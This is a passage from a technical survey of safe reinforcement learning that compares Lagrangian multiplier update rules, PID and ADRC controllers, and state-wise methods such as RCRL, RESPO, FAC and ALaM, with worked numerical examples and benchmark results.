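1. The agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, and the library records the total cost of each completed episode.
2. The algorithm updates the multiplier with λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)), where Ĵ_c is the average recorded cost and d is the limit.
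3. It combines the reward advantage A_r and the cost advantage A_c of each action into (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ). An advantage is the difference between an action's value and the policy's average value in that state.
4. PPO makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It limits how far each update can change the probabilities.
5. The critics train on the same batch, and the next batch comes from the new policy.

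Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost sum to 1, so a large multiplier does not make the policy's updates larger. At λ = 9, for example, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 0.9.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives the same standard rule, using the undiscounted cost of each episode. But not all Lagrangian methods use measured costs. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), the PPO-Lagrangian baseline averages the costs of newly finished episodes, while the TD3-Lagrangian baseline, which adds a multiplier to the off-policy algorithm TD3, uses the cost critic's estimates at newly sampled starting states.

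TD3-Lagrangian therefore has the same weakness as SAC-Lagrangian. If the critic underestimates the cost, the multiplier stops rising while the true cost is still above the limit. In PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier keeps rising as long as the average cost of finished episodes is above the limit.

### How critic errors still reach the policy

The cost advantage in step 3 depends on the critic. PPO normally computes it with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which mixes observed costs with the critic's estimates for later states. With a mixing parameter w, the formula is

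A_c = Σ (γw)^l c_(t+l) + γ(1 − w) Σ (γw)^l V_c(s_(t+l+1)) − V_c(s_t)

where both sums start at l = 0. The last term is the same for every action in s_t, so an error in it adds noise but does not bias the average policy update. The middle term can cause bias because different actions lead to different later states.

With the common settings γ = 0.99 and w = 0.95, the critic's estimate for the next state has a weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.99 in a one-step target, but the weights on its estimates for all future states add up to 0.83. If an action leads into a region where the critic is too low by 1 for ten steps, the action's cost advantage is too low by about 0.38. The advantage still includes any costs the agent incurs there, which partly protects against a critic that has missed a hazard.

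PPO changes the probabilities of actions the agent has just taken rather than searching for actions with a low predicted cost, so it has less opportunity than SAC-Lagrangian to exploit the critic's errors at untried actions. This advantage is only partial, since Gao and colleagues found that cost critics in on-policy methods also consistently underestimate costs. As in SAC-Lagrangian, a high multiplier amplifies the critic's errors. If those errors make dangerous actions look safer than cautious ones, the multiplier can keep climbing without bringing the cost down.

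The multiplier and the critic also weight costs differently. The multiplier's update counts every cost in an episode equally, while a critic with γ = 0.99 discounts a cost 300 steps ahead to about 5% of its value. If an early action causes harm late in the episode, the multiplier rises, but the cost advantage of that action hardly changes.

Measured costs are noisy as well. A batch of 20,000 steps contains 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, the batch average has a standard error of about 9, more than a third of a typical limit of 25. Averaging over more episodes reduces this noise, but some of those episodes then come from older policies, so the average again lags behind the current policy.

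### Why gradient ascent oscillates

The multiplier's update adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. Unless λ reaches zero, its value after k updates is its starting value plus η times the sum of cost minus limit over those updates. The table shows an invented sequence of costs with a limit of 25, η = 0.035 and a starting multiplier of 1.

| Update | Average episode cost | Cost minus limit | λ after the update |
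|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 40 | +15 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 30 | +5 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 15 | −10 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 10 | −15 | 1.53 |
| 7 | 15 | −10 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 25 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 9 | 35 | +10 | 1.53 |

The multiplier peaks when the cost has just fallen to the limit, so it continues to penalize cost heavily after the policy meets the constraint. It is lowest when the cost rises back through the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe this as a 90-degree phase shift (a quarter of a cycle) between the cost and the multiplier. They observed it throughout training on DoggoButton1, a simulated task with a four-legged robot.

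The three-variable model from the worked example shows where the cycle comes from. With measured costs, the estimate y equals the true excess cost x, and the equations for the policy and the multiplier combine into

x″ + αm·x′ + αη·x = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The multiplier acts as the spring, with stiffness αη, and the term αm·x′ acts as friction. As with the perfect critic in that example, the system is stable, but it oscillates when η is greater than αm²/4.

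How quickly the oscillation dies out depends on m, the curvature of the return. With α = 0.01, η = 0.015 and m = 1, each swing is about 94% smaller than the one before. With m = 0.1, the reduction is only 23%, so the policy alternates many times between violating the constraint and being too cautious before it settles.

A lower η would reduce the oscillation, but Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* similarly warns that a high learning rate or starting value for λ can lead to low reward, while low settings can lead to violations.

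### PID control

Stooke and colleagues' remedy adds two terms to the integral. The result is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the multiplier as

λ = max(0, K_P ξ_k + K_I I_k + K_D ∂_k)

with

- ξ_k = J_c(π_k) − d, the present violation
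- I_k = max(0, I_(k−1) + ξ_k), the accumulated violation
- ∂_k = max(0, J_c(π_k) − J_c(π_(k−1))), the latest increase in cost.

The designer chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. The proportional term responds immediately to the current violation, in both directions. In the spring model, it raises the friction from αm to α(m + K_P). With m = 0.1 and K_P = 1, each swing is about 96% smaller than the last, instead of 23%. The quadratic penalty in CAL has the same effect in this model. Stooke and colleagues note that in general such a penalty also introduces the curvature of the constraint, which can weaken the damping, and that PID control leaves the Lagrangian unchanged.

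The integral term keeps the multiplier at the required level after the violation is gone, which a proportional term alone cannot do. If the policy stays within the limit only when λ = 2, and K_P = 0.1, a purely proportional controller can hold λ there only while the violation stays at 20.

The derivative term responds to rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. It ignores falling cost, so it does not lower the multiplier when the policy becomes safer. It is sensitive to noise because it depends on the difference between two noisy averages, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may be prone to instability.

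*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1 for a PID baseline. Suppose the cost limit is 25, the accumulated violation before an update is 100, and the average cost rises from 20 to 35. The proportional, integral and derivative terms are then 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, so λ is 3.6. If the cost falls to 22 at the next update, λ drops to 0.77. With the integral term alone, λ would have gone from 1.10 to 1.07.

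PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations on DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues reported the best results yet on Safety Gym, the benchmark suite that contains this task. PID-controlled multipliers have since become a standard baseline.

### Active disturbance rejection

PID control still leaves the designer three gains to choose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that gains tuned for one task rarely work well on another. They replace PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates the forces that disturb a system and then cancels them. Their simplified model of training is

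J_c″ = f − λ

where J_c″ is the acceleration of the policy's cost and f covers everything apart from the multiplier that affects it, such as noise and the policy's pursuit of reward. (Zhang and colleagues print a plus sign before λ, but their final rule brings the cost under control only with a minus.) An observer keeps a running estimate of f by comparing the cost's actual acceleration with the acceleration that λ should have produced. Its gain, ω, sets how fast this estimate changes.

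The controller also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target r(t), which starts at the current cost and approaches the limit smoothly. If the cost starts at 85 and is not changing, the limit is 25 and the speed parameter is 0.1, the target is about 69 after ten time units, 37 after thirty and 27 after fifty. This allows violations early in training but avoids a sudden jump in the multiplier.

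Let e = J_c − r be the distance from the target. The final rule is

λ = (k_p + ωk_d)e + (k_d + ω)e′ + ωk_p∫e dt − r″

where k_p and k_d are feedback gains. With a constant target, this is a PID controller whose gains depend on k_p, k_d and ω. The observer therefore gives the multiplier no information that a PID controller lacks. What ADRC adds is the moving target and an automatic choice of ω, which the algorithm bases on how abruptly the measured cost has been changing.

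Zhang and colleagues prove that a large enough ω gives a smaller error in the estimate of f than integral control does and, under a further condition, a smaller phase lag. Their proof is for the simplified model and does not include a comparison with a well-tuned PID controller.

In the experiments, ADRC had the lowest violation rate, average violation and average cost in all eight combinations of four algorithms and two tasks. The table shows four of these combinations, and each cell gives the share of training in violation, followed by the average cost.

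| Algorithm and task | Gradient ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% / 43.4 | 62% / 33.7 | 42% / 29.2 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% / 54.2 | 72% / 49.0 | 47% / 30.1 |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% / 43.4 | 70% / 38.9 | 41% / 20.7 |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% / 42.6 | 73% / 41.6 | 71% / 39.7 |

Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. None of these figures measures oscillation directly, though the paper presents them as evidence of less oscillation. On RacecarGoal with PPO, for example, the average cost fell from 49 under PID to 30 under ADRC. A lower average would reduce violations even if the swings stayed the same size. PPO's violation rates on this task also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points under both PID and ADRC.

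In a separate test on the same task, the full controller was in violation for 33% of training, compared with 79% for PID. Removing the moving target raised this to 65%, and removing the observer gain raised it to 54%. The moving target thus mattered at least as much as the observer.

ADRC still needed tuning. When Zhang and colleagues raised k_p from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1, the violation rate rose from 20% to 33% and then to 70%. Every setting did better than PID and gradient ascent, but changing k_p made a larger difference than switching from PID to the worst ADRC setting.

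### The Leiden comparison

Evaluating a method for updating the multiplier requires knowing what the best possible multiplier would have achieved. Spoor and colleagues at Leiden University measured this for PPO on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Four tasks require a simple robot to navigate around hazards, and the other four require a walking or running robot to stay below a speed limit. The study first appeared in October 2025 and was revised in March 2026.

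For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, rescaling the gradients so that λ = 1 gave reward and cost equal weight. The results trace an empirical Pareto frontier, the highest return that PPO reached at each level of cost. For each of two cost limits per task (10 and 25 for navigation, 25 and 400 for speed), they then compared the best fixed multiplier, λ*, with gradient ascent and PID control. With ten random seeds per setting, the experiments took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, or about 57,000 core-hours.

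At a cost limit of 25, the best multiplier ranged from 0.73 on PointPush, where the robot pushes a box to a goal, to 4.33 on PointButton. Tightening PointPush's limit to 10 raised its best multiplier to 2.24. The return gained by permitting more cost varied within a task. On PointCircle, return rose steeply with permitted cost up to about 20 and hardly at all beyond that. On Hopper, the curve was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300 and steep again above that.

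The table gives nine of the sixteen comparisons. Each cell shows return and then cost, averaged over the last 5% of training.

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ* | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| PointPush | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
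| PointPush | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 428.9 | 1,683 / 357.8 | 1,713 / 347.5 |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506.3 | 2,727 / 323.5 | 2,204 / 376.7 |

No update rule was best across all tasks and cost limits. On Ant, PID had the best return among the methods that met the cost limit of 25, while gradient ascent had the best return among those that met the limit of 400. On Hopper and PointPush, gradient ascent did best at the tighter limit and PID at the looser one. On PointGoal, no method met the limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues conclude that testing at a single cost limit can be misleading and recommend testing at several.

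Across the sixteen comparisons, gradient ascent met the limit on average in twelve and PID in nine. PID met six of the eight looser limits but only three of the eight tighter ones. The controller gains probably explain much of this weaker performance. Spoor and colleagues used K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, which left out the derivative term. When K_P and K_I are equal, the proportional term adds only as much as one more update of the integral, which is far too little to damp a swing.

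The integral term also changed very slowly. At K_I = 0.0001, a violation of 20 raises the multiplier by 0.002 per update, and each run had about 1,750 updates. On PointGoal with a limit of 10, the best multiplier was 4.67. Reaching it from the starting value of 1 required an average violation of about 21 over the whole run. The final violation was 17.5, so the multiplier may still have been too low when training ended. Wagner and colleagues' baseline used a K_I a hundred times higher and a K_P a thousand times higher. Spoor and colleagues describe their gains as the most common configuration and acknowledge that they tested no others, so the study provides little evidence of what a well-tuned PID controller can do.

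Because a fixed multiplier cannot oscillate, it helps to separate oscillation from other causes of violation. It still exceeded the limit in seven of the sixteen comparisons. Some of these violations arose because Spoor and colleagues read λ* from a smoothed frontier, but the runs also varied widely. At the limit of 400, the standard deviation of cost across seeds was between 199 and 428 for the fixed multiplier, 35 and 191 for gradient ascent, and 25 and 132 for PID. The same multiplier can evidently produce a safe policy in one run and an unsafe one in another, and feedback from measured cost corrects part of this difference.

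Spoor and colleagues also ran a small test of SAC-Lagrangian on PointCircle with 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian achieved a better trade-off between return and cost. Because the multipliers were fixed, the critic's influence on the multiplier cannot explain the difference.

### Training without a critic

If critic errors reach PPO-Lagrangian's policy through the cost advantage, removing the critic should show how much harm they do. Wagner and colleagues tested this in SB-TRPO, a method for tasks in which any cost counts as failure. The cost limit in these tasks is zero, so measured cost can never be below it and PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier can only rise. They found that PPO-Lagrangian's results depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value.

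SB-TRPO has no multiplier. At each update, it computes the policy change that would most increase reward and the one that would most reduce cost, both within a small permitted distance of the current policy. It then mixes the two, giving the cost-reducing change just enough weight to achieve a fraction β of the largest available cost reduction. Suppose the cost-reducing change would lower cost by 2, the reward-increasing change would raise it by 1, and β = 0.75. The mixture must then lower cost by 1.5, which requires a weight of about 0.83 on the cost-reducing change.

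The standard version uses Monte Carlo to estimate advantages from the rewards and costs collected through the end of each episode. These estimates have no critic bias, but they are noisier. The alternative version uses critics and GAE. The table gives the average return, with unsafe episodes counted as zero, followed by the share of episodes without a violation.

| Task | Monte Carlo, β = 0.75 | Critics, β = 0.75 | Critics, β = 0.8 |
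|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal | 1.4 / 66% | 5.9 / 40% | 2.3 / 62% |
| PointGoal | 1.6 / 68% | 5.0 / 51% | 1.7 / 69% |
| CarCircle | 7.5 / 99% | 10.2 / 96% | 8.0 / 99% |
| Swimmer | 48 / 98% | 0.67 / 100% | 18 / 98% |

At β = 0.75, removing the critics made the agent safer on three of the four tasks and lowered its return on the same three. On CarGoal, the share of safe episodes rose from 40% to 66%. On Swimmer, the fourth task, the version with critics was slightly safer but had almost no return.

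The last column, which Wagner and colleagues added in a later revision, weakens the case against critics. Raising β to 0.8 made the version with critics about as safe as the Monte Carlo version on every task, with similar or slightly higher returns on all but Swimmer. This suggests that on the two Goal tasks and CarCircle, the critics mostly shifted the balance between reward and safety, and a small change in β could reverse that shift. The comparison does not separate the effects of the reward critic and the cost critic. Part of the extra danger may come from the reward critic making the agent better at pursuing reward, rather than from errors in predicted cost.

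## Reachability constraints and a separate multiplier for every state

SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each use a single multiplier to enforce a limit on average cost. A policy can meet this limit and still be unsafe from half of its starting states if it is safe enough from the other half. Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires safety from every starting state where safety is possible, so it needs a separate multiplier for each state. Some of these multipliers have no finite value to converge to, and when one neural network outputs all of them, an update that corrects one can wrongly raise another.

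### The RCRL problem

Let S_0 be the set of starting states and S_f the largest feasible set. V_r^π(s) is the expected return from state s, and V^π(s) is the safety value, the worst violation that the policy will ever reach from s. Inside S_f, RCRL maximises return while keeping the safety value at or below zero. Outside S_f, where every policy eventually violates the constraint, it ignores reward and minimises the safety value:

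max over π: E[V_r^π(s) if s is in S_f, −V^π(s) otherwise]

subject to V^π(s) ≤ 0 for every s in both S_0 and S_f

The average is over starting states. An algorithm cannot compute this objective directly because it does not know S_f in advance. Yu and colleagues therefore use a surrogate Lagrangian that has the same form for every starting state:

min over π, max over λ: E[−V_r^π(s) + λ(s)V^π(s)]

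A neural network, called the multiplier network, maps each state s to a multiplier λ(s). Gradient ascent raises λ(s) where the critic's estimate of V^π(s) is positive and lowers it where the estimate is negative.

The critics learn fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier network. With this order, Yu and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum in a finite, deterministic environment. Their off-policy implementation, which builds on SAC, approximates the order with these settings:

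| Learner | Learning rate, start to end | Gradient steps per update |
|---|---|---|
| Critics | 0.0001 to 0.000001 | 1 |
| Policy | 0.00002 to 0.000001 | 4 |
| Multiplier network | 0.0000006 to 0.0000001 | 12 |

With the delays included, the critics' nominal rate falls from 20 times the policy's to 4 times, and the policy's falls from 100 times the multiplier's to 30 times. But the theorem requires both ratios to grow without limit. In the on-policy version, the critics and the policy have the same learning rate.

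Even the theorem's ideal critic solves only the discounted safety equation, so it can still rate a doomed state as safe.

### When the policy recovers the largest feasible set

If the starting states include all of S_f, every policy that satisfies the RCRL constraint has S_f as its feasible set. The constraint makes the policy safe from every state in S_f, so its feasible set contains S_f, and no policy's feasible set can be larger.

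This result determines the sign of the safety value but not its magnitude. The car, travelling at 20 m/s, can brake at up to 10 m/s². A policy that coasts until the obstacle is 20 m away and then brakes fully is safe from every starting distance at which any policy can be safe. But at 25 m its safety value is 0, while the optimal value is −5.

The guarantee fails when the starting states leave out part of S_f. Suppose every episode starts at 20 m/s and at least 40 m from the obstacle. The gentle policy that brakes at 5 m/s² then satisfies the constraint from every start. It never visits the state at 25 m and 20 m/s, so nothing in the RCRL problem lowers its safety value there from +15 toward the optimal −5. This matters if a gust or a sensor fault puts the agent in an unfamiliar state, or if a safety filter applies the critic to a different policy.

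In practice, coverage can fail even with a broad range of starting states. The algorithm trains on states from a replay buffer, so a state that rarely appears there has little influence on the policy or the multiplier network.

### Why some multipliers grow without bound

An infeasible state, one outside S_f, has a positive safety value under every policy, so every exact multiplier update raises λ(s). For the car at 15 m and 20 m/s, the value is at least +5. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier grows by at least 0.05 per update and reaches at least 500 after 10,000 updates.

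Yu and colleagues stop this growth by capping the multiplier at λ_max. In states where the multiplier has reached this cap, the policy minimises −V_r^π(s) + λ_max V^π(s), so reward has only 1/λ_max of the weight of danger. They prove that the surrogate problem's solution approaches the original problem's as λ_max goes to infinity.

The ceiling has to exceed the multiplier that any feasible state needs, or the policy may violate the constraint there. But a high ceiling can let infeasible states dominate training. Suppose 5% of the sampled states are infeasible and have λ = 100, while the rest have an average λ of 1. The infeasible states then account for 84% of the total weight on safety. The proof avoids this conflict by assuming that the policy's behaviour in feasible and infeasible states can be set independently. A neural-network policy uses the same parameters for both, so a large update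 for an infeasible state may worsen its behaviour in a feasible one.

### Learned sets and true sets

The double integrator, a point that accelerates along a line, is simple enough to check against a known answer. The agent chooses an acceleration between −0.5 and 0.5, and its position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. When it moves right at speed v, it needs a distance of v² to stop, so it can stay safe only from positions up to 5 − v². At speed 2, the limit is position 1. Above a speed of about 3.2, no position is safe. The largest feasible set therefore covers about 42% of the states that currently satisfy the constraint.

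Yu and colleagues plotted RCRL's learned set against a numerical solution and found a very close match. A controller based on a control barrier function, a hand-designed measure of danger, gave a smaller set. They compared the sets visually and did not measure the error.

Their second test used a simulated two-rotor drone that had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. The state has 12 dimensions, and Yu and colleagues had no true set to compare with the learned one. Slices of the learned set at three vertical speeds looked physically reasonable, with states near the edge of the permitted band counted as unsafe when the drone was moving outward. Over five runs, RCRL learned to follow the circle without leaving the band. The version with a control barrier function also avoided violations, but its drone only moved horizontally. SAC-Lagrangian had higher returns but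 many more violations.

This test at least roughly met the coverage condition, because episodes started from a wide range of positions, speeds and tilts, some of them outside the permitted band. Yu and colleagues note that RCRL explores the boundary of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it, which causes more violations early in training.

### RESPO's estimate of whether a state can be made safe

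Ganai and colleagues objected in 2023 that RCRL gives an agent outside the feasible set no reason to return to it. Suppose the current violation is 2, and the agent can either recover after three steps or stay at 2 forever. The safety value is 2 in both cases, even with discounting, because the update takes the larger of the present violation and the next state's value. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of violations is 5.9 if the agent recovers and 200 if it does not.

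Their algorithm, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), therefore combines the cost value V_c^π with p(s), its learned estimate of the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint from s. The full objective is

min over π, max over λ: E[(1 − p(s))(−V_r^π(s) + λV_c^π(s)) + p(s)V_c^π(s)]

The objective is an ordinary Lagrangian where p is 0 and counts only cost where p is 1. Because p already varies from state to state, λ can be a single number. Ganai and colleagues prove that if some policy can bring the agent back to safety in finitely many steps and γ is close enough to 1, the optimal policy also brings it back.

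The algorithm learns p from the agent's own experience, through the rule

p(s) = max{1 if s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, γp(s′)}

As in the learning-rate experiment described earlier, p learns more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier, so its errors tend to correct themselves. If p is too high at a state that could be safe, reward has little weight there, the policy learns to avoid cost, and p falls. If p is too low at an infeasible state, the agent violates the constraint and p rises.

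Ganai and colleagues used initial learning rates of 0.001 for the critics, 0.0003 for the policy, 0.0001 for p and 0.00005 for the multiplier, all decaying linearly to zero. Neighbouring rates differ by a factor of two to three. Raising p's rate tenfold made it equal to the critics' rate, while lowering it tenfold put it below the multiplier's. Both changes roughly halved the reward and left violations mostly unchanged. Hundredfold changes in either direction brought the reward close to zero. These results support the order of the learning rates, but they do not show whether larger gaps between the rates, in the same order, would work better.

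The proof also needs a large multiplier, since only then is the current policy close to the safest one. Ganai and colleagues derive a sufficient ceiling,

R_max / ((1 − γ)γ^T H P)

where R_max is the largest reward per step, T is the episode length, H is the smallest difference between two cost levels, and P is the smallest non-zero probability of reaching a state. With R_max = H = P = 1, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, this is about 2.3 million. A multiplier of that size would drown out reward wherever p is below 1 and some cost remains, so practical runs depend on a much smaller value being enough.

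On the double integrator, RESPO's agent returned to the feasible set from outside it, and RCRL's did not. This version of the task assigned a cost of 1 to every violation, whatever its size, so RCRL's safety value was close to 1 throughout the infeasible region. A cost that increased with the size of the violation would have given RCRL more guidance. On PointButton, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. When Ganai and colleagues kept p but replaced the cost value with the safety value, violations were very high. Much of RESPO's improvement in safety therefore seems to come from counting every violation rather than only the worst one.

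### A safety certificate that learns last

RCRL's safety function has to learn fast because it describes the current policy. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, reversed the order, with the policy fastest, the multiplier network next and the safety function slowest. Their safety function is a certificate, an energy-like function φ that is low in safe states. The policy has to satisfy

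φ(s′) < max{φ(s) − η, 0}

at every step, where η is a small constant. In other words, φ must fall when it is positive and must otherwise stay below zero. A certificate is valid if every state offers some action that meets this condition.

For obstacle avoidance, the certificate has the form

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·(rate of change of d)

where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min is the smallest permitted distance. The algorithm learns σ, n and k. Take the braking car with σ = 0, n = 1 and d_min = 5 m. At speed v the certificate is 5 − d + kv, and under full braking it changes at a rate of v − 10k. With k = 0, it rises whenever the car is moving, so near the obstacle no action meets the condition. For speeds up to 20 m/s, k has to be at least 2. But with k = 2, φ reaches zero 45 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, although the car needs only 25 m to stop and keep its 5 m margin. A valid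 certificate can therefore be very conservative if its formula fits the dynamics poorly.

The certificate's loss is the average amount by which the best available policy breaks the condition. A half-trained policy may break the condition even if the certificate is valid, so the certificate should change only after the policy and the multiplier have had time to adjust. At the optimum, states where some action satisfies the condition add nothing to the constraint term. In all other states, the multiplier λ is at its ceiling, λ_max, so the constraint term equals λ_max times the certificate's loss. Ma and colleagues can therefore train the policy, the multiplier and the certificate on a single objective, and they prove convergence to a local optimum. They also update the policy most often and the certificate least often to help keep training stable.

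Of the methods tested, only this one learned policies with no violations in all six Safety Gym environments. The same algorithm with plain distance as its certificate was the least safe. A hand-tuned certificate worked in some environments but failed with larger obstacles. The learned certificate led to somewhat less reward than the other methods when the agent had to reach a goal, and similar reward when it had to push a box.

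The two orders are compatible. RCRL's critic estimates the value of a particular policy, so it is wrong as soon as that policy changes. The certificate is a condition that some policy must be able to satisfy, and its correct form does not depend on the current policy.

### Feasible Actor-Critic

RCRL took its multiplier network from an earlier method. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, required the cost value, rather than the safety value, to stay within a limit d at every feasible starting state. Their algorithm, FAC, updates the multiplier network's weights w by

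w ← w + η(Q_c(s, a) − d)∇λ_w(s)

where ∇λ_w(s) is the gradient of the multiplier at s with respect to the weights. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, implements the same method and passes the network's output through a softplus function, log(1 + e^z), to keep every multiplier positive.

At the solution, a state's multiplier is zero where the limit does not restrict the policy, positive and finite where the cost value is exactly at the limit, and infinite where no policy can meet the limit. Ma and colleagues use this pattern to tell whether a state is feasible, treating a multiplier above 2 as infinite in their experiments. In one PointButton episode, the multiplier rose above 2 while moving blocks surrounded the robot and fell as they cleared. A multiplier that keeps growing suggests that every policy would fail, whereas a cost value above the limit may only mean that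 the current policy is poor.

The table compares FAC with three methods that limit average cost: CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which is based on a predecessor of PPO. An episode counts as dangerous if more than 10% of its actions are unsafe.

| Task | Measure | FAC | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton | Return | 17.1 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| | Unsafe actions | 6.4% | 13.2% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
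| | Dangerous episodes out of 100 | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
| CarGoal | Return | 7.5 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| | Unsafe actions | 6.1% | 16.7% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| | Dangerous episodes out of 100 | 8 | 77 | 69 | 47 |

A policy whose average is near the limit will exceed it in about half of its episodes, as the Lagrangian baselines did, but FAC's average was well below the limit. A single multiplier with a stricter limit might also have prevented many of these violations, but the experiment did not test this.

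Ma and colleagues also prove that, under strong convexity assumptions, a policy trained with separate multipliers earns at least as much reward as one trained with a single multiplier. But if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the limit everywhere also meets it on average, so the stricter problem cannot have a higher maximum reward, and the two rewards must be equal. In practice, FAC earned less than every baseline on the two navigation tasks and more on three speed-limited robot tasks. Since FAC builds on SAC and the baselines are on-policy, the base algorithm may explain part of the difference.

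FAC updates the multiplier network less often than the critics and starts training it only when the cost value nears the limit. Ma and colleagues say this greatly improved stability but acknowledge that FAC still oscillates and is sensitive to how the multiplier network learns. Ganai and colleagues later ran FAC with a limit of zero, and its average multiplier grew to nine times RESPO's. The multipliers can hardly fall when the limit is zero, as is also true of PPO-Lagrangian. The resulting policies were usually safe but earned little reward.

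### Why a multiplier network oscillates

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) propose ALaM in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* to remove this oscillation. They identify three ways a network worsens the familiar oscillation of a single multiplier.

The first is that penalties spill over into neighbouring safe states, because an update that raises λ at a hazard changes weights that those states share. Another is forgetting. When the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the training data shift toward other states, and later updates can erase a penalty that is still needed. The third problem is that gradient ascent on the weights is not gradient ascent on the multiplier function. Let F(s) be the constraint violation at s. True dual ascent would change λ(s) by ηF(s) and leave other states alone. A gradient step at s instead changes the multiplier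 at any state s′ by about

ηF(s) × (∇λ(s) · ∇λ(s′))

A linear network with two weights shows both the spillover and the distorted step. Suppose a hazardous state has features (2, 1) and a violation of +1, a nearby safe state has features (1, 2) and a violation of −0.5, and the step size is 0.1. Dual ascent should change the two multipliers by +0.1 and −0.05. One gradient step on both states instead changes the weights by (0.15, 0), which raises the hazardous state's multiplier by 0.3, three times the intended amount, and raises the safe state's multiplier by 0.15 when it should fall.

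### ALaM's regression target

ALaM adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, as CAL does for a single multiplier, but applies it in each state. It then trains the multiplier network by regression, with the squared distance to this target as the loss:

λ_target(s) = max{λ(s) + ρF(s), 0}

where ρ is the strength of the penalty. The target has the same form as CAL's effective multiplier, computed separately for each state. In the linear example, regression can reach both correct multipliers exactly, by changing the weights by about (0.083, −0.067).

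Where the target is positive, the first regression step moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, because the gradient of the squared error is −2ρF(s)∇λ(s). The methods can differ if the target stays fixed over several steps, since later regression steps correct the spillover from the first. They can also differ where the target is zero, because regression stops pushing λ(s) down once it reaches zero. For example, if λ(s) = 0.02, F(s) = −0.1 and ρ = 5, the regression error is 0.02, whereas gradient ascent would push on the shared weights as if the error were 0.5.

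SAC-ALaM, the algorithm built on SAC, takes five small regression steps after every 200 policy updates. The multiplier network's learning rate is 0.00001, a tenth of the rate for the other networks. If the average violation is still too large, the algorithm multiplies ρ by 1.01, up to a maximum of 5.

SAC-ALaM sets F to the cost value minus a tolerance of 0.1, which makes the multipliers rise quickly and fall slowly. Since the cost value cannot be negative, F is never below −0.1, and with ρ = 5 the target is at most 0.5 below the present multiplier. A cost value of 2 would put the target 9.5 above it. Some distant violations also fall within the tolerance. With γ = 0.99, a single violation 230 steps ahead has a cost value just under 0.1.

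### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues prove that ALaM's multipliers converge to an optimal multiplier function λ* and that any limit of the policies is globally optimal. The key step is the inequality

‖λ_(k+1) − λ*‖² ≤ ‖λ_k − λ*‖² − ‖λ_(k+1) − λ_k‖²

No update can therefore take the multipliers farther from λ*, which rules out growing oscillations.

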